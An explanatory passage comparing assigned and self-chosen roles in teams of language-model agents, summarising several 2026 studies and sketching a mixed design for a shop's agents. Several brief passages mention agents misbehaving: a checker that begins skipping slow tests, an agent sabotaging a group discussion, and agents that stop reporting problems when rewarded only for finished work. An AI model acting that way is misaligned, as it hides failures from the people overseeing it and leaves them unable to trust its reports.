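Even if three identical agents choose independently and uniformly at random among planner, builder and checker, the chance that they fill all three roles is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%. They would usually leave at least one role empty, for example by producing two planners, a builder and no checker.

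Yuan and colleagues had more success when they prompted each agent to work out how the whole team should divide the balls and then take the part its label implies. For example, both agents might number the balls from left to right and assign the first to the Leader and the second to the Follower. In games where the agents had to split up, this raised the success rate from 40.7% to 99.3%. It works because the agents are alike, so they tend to arrive at the same division.

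A fixed order also separates identical agents, because the second agent sees finished work that the first did not see. Announcing intentions may have helped so little in the pilot because identical agents that read about the same clash can all switch to the same new role.

### Did choosing a role help?

Unlike a coordinator's team, agents that act in turn both choose their roles and read finished work. A later agent can correct an earlier one's mistakes or add a missing section whatever its role is, so the 14% gain does not isolate the effect of choosing roles. Dochkina attributes the gain to finished work being more useful to an agent than intentions, old records or somebody else's plan. That is plausible, but it supports letting agents read one another's work, which a designer can also do with assigned roles.

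The pilot scores make the gap in the evidence easier to see:

| | Agents work at the same time | Agents work in turn and read finished work |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns roles | 0.640 | – |
| Agents choose roles | 0.503 | 0.724 |

When the agents worked at the same time, they did worse with free choice than with assigned roles. If reading finished work helped agents with assigned roles as much as it helped those who chose freely, the missing team would score 0.640 + (0.724 − 0.503) = 0.861, well above all the others. That estimate is probably too high, because a coordinator already prevents much of the duplication that reading finished work prevents. Still, the pilot gives no evidence that free choice by itself raised the score.

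A closer test compared free and fixed roles in teams of eight. Claude scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a gain of 3.5%. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a loss of 9.6%. On the judge's 16-point scale, Claude gained about a third of a point and GLM-5 lost almost one point. Dochkina reports no significance test for either difference, but concludes that free choice helps models above a certain level of capability and harms those below it.

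Two models are too few to establish such a threshold. GLM-5 is also one of the models that did 12% better when it acted in turn. If it benefits from acting in turn but does worse when it picks its own role, the benefit more likely comes from seeing earlier agents' finished work than from choosing a role. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used teams of different sizes.

Dochkina also points out that Claude scored only 0.689 in a network of 32 agents with fixed roles, compared with 0.875 when it acted in turn. DeepSeek scored higher with fixed roles, at 0.978 compared with 0.829. The two set-ups differ in too many respects for either result to be strong evidence about the effect of freedom to choose roles.

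The judge is another weakness. Dochkina acknowledges that language models may prefer long answers when they grade, and agents that add to one another's work could well produce longer ones. Software tests avoid this problem. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five identical agents 20 programming subtasks, such as the parts of a mathematics library. Either the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance or the agents claimed them while they worked:

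| Median result | Assigned subtasks | Self-claimed subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with a single agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The teams whose agents chose their own tasks were typically slower than one agent alone. Agents edited the same file simultaneously, replaced another agent's finished code, or started on a function before the code it depended on existed. But these teams spent less time waiting for slow agents, because a fast agent could take over unfinished work.

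None of the agents had a named role, so these results are about how subtasks were allocated. The researchers also knew in advance which subtasks depended on others, which designers often don't. The agents worked at the same time, so the experiment is stronger evidence against letting agents choose without coordination than against having them act in turn.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

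A better experiment would keep the model, the order of the agents, the number of calls and the access to finished work the same, and vary only the roles. It would need four teams:

1. Each agent chooses its own role when its turn comes.
2. A coordinator assigns all the roles before the first agent starts.
3. Each agent receives the role that the agent in its position chose when the first team did the same task.
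4. Nobody mentions roles. Each agent is free to add whatever the answer still lacks.

The first and third teams have roles from the same source, so if the first beats the third, agents gain from fitting a role to the work in front of them. If the third beats the second, agents write better roles than a coordinator does. If the fourth does as well as the first, the roles contribute nothing, and the benefit comes from reading and extending earlier work. Running the second and third teams again without access to finished work would show how much that access helps.

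The tasks should have checkable results, such as code with hidden tests. People could grade written plans without knowing which team produced them.

### Five thousand role names

Teams of eight agents in Dochkina's study used 5,006 different role names. In one sample of ten tasks, 16 agents acting in turn used 115 different names. An index of how consistently agents keep the same role from one task to the next fell almost to zero. Dochkina takes this as evidence that agents reinvent their specialization for each task.

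However, agents with different role names may behave the same way. "Security reviewer", "security auditor" and "access risk analyst" count as three roles even if the agents look for the same faults. Orogat and colleagues found that changing an agent's job title had almost no effect on its work. To show that the roles differ, researchers would have to classify each agent's contributions without seeing its role name.

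With 64 agents, 54% of the role names occurred only once. A role that one agent holds for a single task is hard to distinguish from a description of that task, because nobody else has had time to rely on it and no later holder inherits its duties.

Abstention is better evidence of a change in behaviour, since an agent either contributes or doesn't. Claude sat out voluntarily in 8.6% of cases and GLM-5 in 0.8%. In one experiment, agents acting in turn failed to contribute 60 times, and Dochkina classes 38 of these as voluntary. (A caption in the paper gives the voluntary share as 38%, but 38 out of 60 is 63%.) The coordinator also decided to leave out 60 agents. Dochkina links voluntary abstention to higher quality, but the evidence is again the two protocols' scores, 0.875 and 0.767, which cannot show whether the team would have done worse if the abstaining agents had contributed.

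Dochkina also tested how teams of 32 agents recover from disruption by removing random agents, removing the best-connected agent, or changing the model used by a quarter of the team. In each case, quality returned to its earlier level within one iteration. But these teams worked in a network that linked every agent to every other, and did not use the acting-in-turn protocol. The most resilient set-up gave agents subtasks that matched their accumulated skills. These tests therefore don't show that agents recover quickly because they are free to choose their roles.

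### Why roles settle in some groups

Agents in another 2026 experiment appeared to settle into lasting specialties. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a small rural society of 18 agents for 30 rounds. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives. In each round, the agents formed communities, discussed their plans and decided how to divide their labour among three goods. Each community then pooled its goods and shared them out according to its members' preferences.

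Ji and colleagues used a "lock-in" score to measure how far agents specialized when nobody assigned the work. The score levelled off at 0.972 when all agents started with equal skills. It reached 0.985, and did so sooner, when each group started out better at producing a different good. In the second case, the designers had supplied the beginnings of a division of labour.

The rules of the simulation give agents a reason to keep doing the same work:

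- new skill = old skill + share of labour spent on the good
- output = share of labour × ln(1 + skill)

An agent with a skill of 2 that spends a whole round on one good produces ln 3, or 1.10 units. Its skill rises to 3, so the same effort produces ln 4, or 1.39 units, in the next round, which is 26% more. The society needs the same three goods every round, and the agents remember whom they trust. Practice therefore makes an agent more useful in its present work, much as it lowered the thresholds of Theraulaz and colleagues' simulated ants.

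In Dochkina's free-form teams, every task was different and taking a role once did not make the model better at it the next time, so an agent lost nothing by calling itself an architect on one task and an analyst on the next. Dochkina's other set-ups support this explanation. Where agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks that matched them, the index of role stability was 0.750 with four agents and 0.906 with 64.

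But the lock-in score is weaker evidence of specialization than it looks. Ji and colleagues define it in two ways, once as the similarity between an agent's preferences and its skills, and once as the similarity between its labour and its skills. Take the second definition and two agents that start with a skill of 2 in each good:

| How the agent spends 30 rounds | Final skills | Lock-in score |
|---|---|---|
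| All its time on the first good | 32, 2, 2 | 0.996 |
| A third of its time on each good | 12, 12, 12 | 1 |

The generalist scores slightly higher than the specialist. A score near 1 means agents do work that fits their skills, but they may all be doing the same mix of work. The specialization and utilization measures that Davtyan and colleagues applied to image networks would be more informative.

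Ji and colleagues also gave their agents modules for emotion, moral judgment and social identity. A version without these modules had a lock-in score of 0.979, slightly higher than the full version's 0.971 over the last five rounds. With Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, both versions scored 0.833. The modules affected whose proposals the agents accepted but are evidently not needed for a high lock-in score.

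### How agents come to differ

Other researchers have looked for differences in groups where nobody assigned or asked for roles. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different language models in a group chat to plan, in most runs, a food delivery app. The prompt gave each agent only a neutral name and a list of the others. Two further models then classified all 13,786 messages from 208 runs, for example by whether the agent took the lead, agreed with someone or discussed technical design. The table shows how similar the agents' resulting profiles were, with 1 meaning identical:

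| Group | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Different models, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of one model | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

Different models therefore behaved differently, but only if they knew something about the group. El Kandoussi also ran each model alone and found these kinds of behaviour in 4.2% of messages, compared with 64.3% in groups. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with.

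An eighth agent in the chat was out of service and returned only an error notice. The other agents responded to this 13 times across 6 of the 21 standard runs, and didn't react in the other 15. In eight of the responses they only noted that the agent was missing, in two they took over its work, and in three they redistributed it. These few cases come close to roles in the full sense, since the other agents expected a contribution and reacted when it didn't come.

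Lasting memory may let differences between agents grow. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with long-term memories and no assigned task. The agents' self-directed work became easier to tell apart, but their conversation did not. Two of them ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet one mostly wrote essays while the other composed more than a thousand pieces of music. One agent came to be addressed most often, and another addressed the others most often. The study was observational, and the researchers kept changing the system as it ran, so they cannot attribute the differences to memory alone.

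*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether such differences help. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents can't reach a target of 53 unless their guesses differ. If they all correct their guesses by the same amount, the total can also keep swinging between too high and too low.

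Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. With plain instructions, any differences between the agents were random and temporary. When each agent had a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality, the differences lasted. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes, for instance, that some agents consistently guessed lower numbers. The differences became stronger and more complementary when the agents were also told to think about what the others might do. The agents were given their personas, but no persona included an instruction to guess low.

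The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups succeeded. Riedl then measured each group's synergy, the information about what happens next that agents' guesses provide only in combination, and its redundancy, the information that their guesses share. Neither predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Agents apparently have to contribute different things while pursuing the same target, though this is a statistical association in one simple game.

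A team can also fail to use helpful differences among its members. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four language models without assigned roles discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. On five sets of test questions, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their expert, meaning the member that did best on each question. This standard is demanding because the expert changes from question to question, but the teams fell short even when the researchers told them who the expert was.

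The main problem was that the other agents looked for a compromise between the expert's answer and their own. Larger teams compromised more and did worse. Compromising also limited the damage when one agent tried to sabotage the group, because the others didn't defer to that agent either. In the shop, three agents that discuss a faulty discount code as equals may abandon a correct diagnosis that one of them has already made.

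## What does each way cost in adaptability, predictability and accountability?

Most experiments so far measured how well or how fast a team did a particular job. An owner also has to consider what happens when the job changes, whether the agents can anticipate one another, and how to find out who is at fault when something goes wrong.

### When the work changes

An assigned role depends on assumptions about the work and about the agent in the role. Suppose the shop's owner expected most requests to need code, but the next one is for product descriptions in four languages. The builder has little to do, and no agent has the duty to translate. *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem in JaCaMo, a platform for programming agent organizations. An agent that takes a role there does not know all the goals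 it may later receive, because the organization can create new ones during the run. If the agent has no plan for a new goal, obliging it to achieve it doesn't help.

Fixed assignments also leave agents waiting for slower ones. When Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned a team's subtasks in advance, the typical wait per round was 1.73 seconds if most subtasks were independent and 3.91 seconds if half of the subtasks formed a chain, in which each needed the one before.

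Agents that divide the work themselves can respond to such problems, but they must first find out what the others are doing. Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organizing teams sent more messages than teams with assigned subtasks and had more rounds in which agents talked without finishing anything. A team that uses three times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as a single agent and works twice as fast has an excess cost of 1. The median excess cost was 0.02 when subtasks were assigned and 1.17 when agents claimed their own.

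A team also has only so much time to spend on coordination before it would be better off as a single agent. If n agents can share a fraction p of the work and the rest has to happen in sequence, Amdahl's law from computer engineering gives the greatest possible speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With five agents and half the work that must be done in sequence, the maximum speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.67. The team needs at least 60% of the time one agent would take, so if coordination takes another 40%, the team saves no time.

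Neither drawback is inevitable. Designers can write rules for reassigning roles while the system is running, as designers of robot soccer teams do, and agents can organize themselves without long negotiations. In *Self-Organising Agent Organisations* (2009), simulated agents changed their working relationships using only their own history of interactions, and did almost as well as a central allocation method that served as an upper bound. But such agents need a history that is still relevant. An agent that has worked only on discount codes learns little from that history about who should translate.

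### Anticipating one another

In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that participants in a joint activity must be able to predict one another, because no single participant controls the outcome. They cite the biologist W. J. Smith's example of some male birds that learn their neighbours' songs and where each neighbour belongs. These birds need much less effort to re-establish a boundary with a known neighbour than to work one out with a stranger.

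A known role lets agents that haven't worked together skip much of this learning. A builder that has never worked with the shop's checker can still plan on an answer within two hours. If the agents form their own roles, the builder has to learn the checker's habits or rely on signals. Feltovich and colleagues were developing rules for such signals for a flying robot that would help astronauts. One rule requires the robot to signal for several seconds before moving more than a set distance. The shop's agents could likewise mark a file before editing it. Signals are less useful to identical agents that all choose at once, which is one reason to have them act in a fixed order.

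The main drawback of known roles is rigidity. Feltovich and colleagues quote Smith's warning that "conformity cannot cope well with changing or novel events". They argue for predictability by analogy with animals and human cultures, without comparing agent teams. Their argument also assumes that agents keep to their roles. If the builder relies on a checker that has begun to skip slow tests, the known role makes things worse, because the builder might otherwise have run those tests itself.

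The owner also needs to predict the team's behaviour. Picard, Hübner and colleagues (2009), in *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a range from full adaptation to full checkability. Designers who write down the organization can check some of its properties before it runs, such as whether a breach triggers a sanction. Kantert, Tomforde and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Intelligent Test Loop*, call testing a severe challenge when the structure appears only at run time.

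There are too many possible arrangements for anyone to test them all. If each of three agents can take any of three roles, there are 27 combinations for one task and more than 14 million sequences of combinations for five tasks. But the owner can make sure that some rules hold in every one of them. For example, if the release system rejects any approval by an agent that has edited the change, no agent can approve its own work, whichever agents build and check the change.

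### Choosing roles and learning to fill them

Team members may know one another's abilities better than an outsider does, which is a good reason to let them choose their roles. *Endogenous role assignment and team performance* (Cooper and Sutter, 2018) tested this with 592 students in Innsbruck, using a trading game in which one role is much harder than the other.

The seller has an item worth 90, 600 or 1,200 points, each equally likely, and knows which. The item is worth 50% more to the buyer, who doesn't know its value and makes one bid. The seller only has to accept any bid that is at least the item's value. The buyer has to realize that a bid of 600 wins the item only if it is worth 90 or 600. Its average value is then 345 to the seller and 517.5 to the buyer, so the buyer loses 82.5 points on average when the bid is accepted. A bid of 90 wins the item only if it is worth 90, but the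 buyer then gains 45 points.

All the students first played ten rounds as buyers against a computer. Most then formed pairs for another thirty rounds, with one partner as buyer and the other as seller. Partners traded with members of other pairs and split their earnings equally, so both benefited from having the better bidder as buyer. Half the pairs received their roles at random, and the other half chose them jointly. Within each half, some pairs could chat about how to play.

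When partners chose their roles, the one who had bid lower in the first ten rounds became the buyer in 71% of pairs without general chat and 65% of pairs with it. But these buyers learned more slowly. After allowing for earlier bidding, Cooper and Sutter found that they bid about 73 points more than buyers with randomly assigned roles. This more than offset the benefit of better matching. Overall, bids were 12.5 points higher when partners chose their roles, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

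One possible reason is that pairs that had to choose roles were less likely to discuss the advantage of low bids. In the chat records, 35% of them did so, compared with 63% of pairs with random roles. To find out whether the extra task had simply distracted them, Cooper and Sutter gave other pairs random roles and two logic puzzles to solve during the chat. Only 30% of these pairs discussed low bids, but the increase in their bids was less than half as large and was not statistically significant.

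Cooper and Sutter therefore favour an emotional explanation. In another group that chose roles, buyers reported more envy than sellers and valued keeping their role less (€0.72 compared with €1.00). This evidence is weak because nobody gave the same questionnaire to buyers with random roles, who may dislike the harder job just as much. Cooper and Sutter also describe buyers as more inclined to punish people who harm them, but buyers appeared less inclined to do so in an imagined division of €100. The least they would accept was €24 on average, compared with €31.90 for sellers.

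If envy is the cause, we have little reason to expect the same effect in software. An ordinary language model also has less learning to disrupt, because it doesn't update its weights between rounds, though it can still learn from the record of earlier rounds. Distraction could affect agents with a limited number of messages, but the puzzles suggest that it explains only part of the effect. Only 9 of the 60 pairs that could chat and choose mentioned earlier results when they discussed who should be the buyer, and this may be the more useful finding for software. The shop's agents could compare their past test results automatically, use them to settle their roles, and keep the discussion for the work.

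### Who answers for a failure

Being accountable means having to explain your conduct to someone who may judge it. When designers assign roles, they settle in advance who must explain what. For example, if an untested change goes live, the owner can ask the agent assigned to test changes. But if the agents formed their roles during the run, the owner first has to find out whether any of them had taken on the testing.

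But assigning an agent a duty doesn't always make it accountable for that duty. A JaCaMo agent can receive a goal it has no plan for. The agent never claimed that it could achieve the goal, and the organization had no way of knowing that it couldn't. Baldoni and colleagues' protocol, ADOPT, therefore separates taking a role from accepting its goals. An agent first joins the organization in a role. The organization then proposes particular goals, and the agent accepts only those it can achieve. By accepting a goal, the agent takes responsibility for achieving it, and the organization can legitimately expect the result.

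Acceptance matters just as much when agents choose their own work. An agent that claims a task after reading its description has accepted it more clearly than one given it in a prompt. Self-chosen roles can therefore provide clear accountability, as long as somebody records the choice.

Even then, the agent that accepted a task is not always the one that caused its failure. In an example from Baldoni and colleagues, Carol hires Bob to fill the cracks in her walls and Alice to paint them white. Bob uses a dark filler because he has an open tin and nobody has told him what colour to use. Alice now needs twice as much paint and can't paint the walls well on the agreed terms. Bob made her job more difficult, and Carol could have told him what Alice needed.

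Anyone investigating such a failure has to collect the facts, put each action in context and then judge it. For a team whose roles formed during the run, this would require records of:

- which agent accepted each task, when, and in what words
- every later change or handover, and who agreed to it
- what information and tools the agent had at the time
- what it delivered, and any problems it reported

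Accountability can also help before a task has failed. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, treat it as a way of passing on feedback, so that the organization can act when an agent runs into trouble. This works only if agents report problems, and training can make them do so less often, as happened with Avalon-M1's reports to humans.

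### Fixed limits and open work

Designers can combine the two ways by fixing goals, permissions and prohibitions and letting the agents divide the work. Feltovich and colleagues propose policies that the platform enforces whether or not an agent knows about them. Within those limits, the agent is free to deal with unexpected problems. The owner can also change a policy during the run, for example by suspending all releases during a sale.

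Agents can also revise the organization itself. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2004), in *Using the MOISE+ for a Cooperative Framework of MAS Reorganisation*, divide this into four phases and tried it with robot soccer players. In the shop, it could go like this:

1. Monitoring: the agents notice that changes wait half a day for the checker.
2. Design: they propose a second checker, or letting builders check one another's work.
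3. Selection: they compare the likely delays and costs and choose the second option.
4. Implementation: they update the role descriptions and hand over the waiting changes.

The first and last phases are harder than they look. Picard and colleagues point out that a team may miss its goals for reasons unrelated to its organization. If a slow test server is holding up changes, new roles won't help. Agents may also still have commitments from a role that no longer exists. If the shop abolishes the planner role, somebody still has to answer the question that the planner promised to settle by Friday.

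Picard and colleagues distinguish this explicit reorganization from self-organization, in which agents act on local information without a picture of the whole. As future work, they suggest combining the two by making some limits unbreakable but letting agents break others to try new arrangements.

Engineers who rely on self-organization design the agents' local rules instead of the final division of labour. Noël and Zambonelli (2015), in *Methodological Guidelines for Engineering Self-organization and Emergence*, use the example of robots searching an unknown building for victims, each of whom needs several robots. A robot moves towards victims or unexplored areas it can see, and reports them to other robots. If it sees neither, it uses what other robots have passed on. The engineers decide what a robot can sense and communicate, but the number of robots that gather around each victim depends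 on what the robots find.

Engineers can't easily tell whether such rules work by reading them, so they run simulations with different maps, groups of victims and broken robots. The results apply only to similar conditions. PosoMAS's *Agent Organisation Design*, a guide for developers, advises considering self-organization early because it affects how they test, deploy and operate the system.

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* provides some direct evidence for a mixed design with language models. It introduces LATTE, in which a lead and four workers share a graph of each subtask's dependencies, owner and progress. Workers can claim subtasks that are ready and add new ones they discover. Only the lead can assign work, take it back from a stalled worker, close a subtask or order a check.

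The researchers compared LATTE with four other designs on data analysis, debugging and extending a code library. LATTE used about 45% fewer tokens than the design that used the next fewest, in which the lead planned and assigned everything at the start and nobody could revise the plan. Its overall accuracy was 80%, compared with 74% for a team of equals and 70% for a leader that assigned all the work, but these gaps are small for the number of runs. The reduction in tokens is therefore the stronger result, and it shows the value of being able to revise the plan, though not how much of that value came from workers choosing their own tasks.

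### A mixed design for the shop

The shop's owner could keep the planner in its role and let the other two agents, B and C, decide for each change who builds and who checks:

| Duty or decision | Fixed or open? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| No agent approves a change it has edited | Fixed; the release system enforces it | One faulty agent must not be able to reach customers alone |
| The planner writes no code | Fixed; it has no editing tool | At least one agent can then always check a change |
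| Only the owner deletes customer records | Fixed; no agent has access | Nobody can undo the damage |
| C backs up the records every day | Fixed; the owner gets an alert if no backup appears | Nobody would notice a missing backup until it was needed |
| Agents report missing tools and missed deadlines | Fixed; a script looks for silent agents | Agents rewarded only for finished work may stop reporting |
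| Who builds and who checks each change | Open | It depends on who is free and has the right tools |
| How to divide a request | Open; the planner starts the list and the others can add to it | Some work becomes visible only in the code |

Suppose the owner asks for a page where customers can return goods. The planner lists the subtasks, and B claims the refund calculation. B writes a first version, then finds it can't access the payment company's test account. It reports this and notes that an order can contain several items. The planner puts the subtask back on the list. C has access to the account, so it accepts the work and finishes it.

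B and C have now both edited the change, so neither can approve it. That leaves the planner to run the listed tests and approve the release. The planner is more independent than B or C because it wrote none of the code, but it is not fully independent, because it wrote the list of tests and may overlook what it left out.

A week later, a customer returns one of two shirts and gets the money back for both. The records show that C accepted the task "refund the order" and did exactly that. They also show that the planner read B's note about several items but never added a test for returning only one of them. The planner is therefore accountable for the missing test. If the owner had looked only at who wrote the faulty line, they would have blamed C, and the next list of tests might have had the same gap.

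The design makes the shop more dependent on the planner. If the planner had stalled that afternoon, nobody could have reassigned the refund calculation or approved the result. The owner could let B or C take over the list if the planner sends nothing for an hour, but should not let them approve results, so the returns page would have to wait for the owner.
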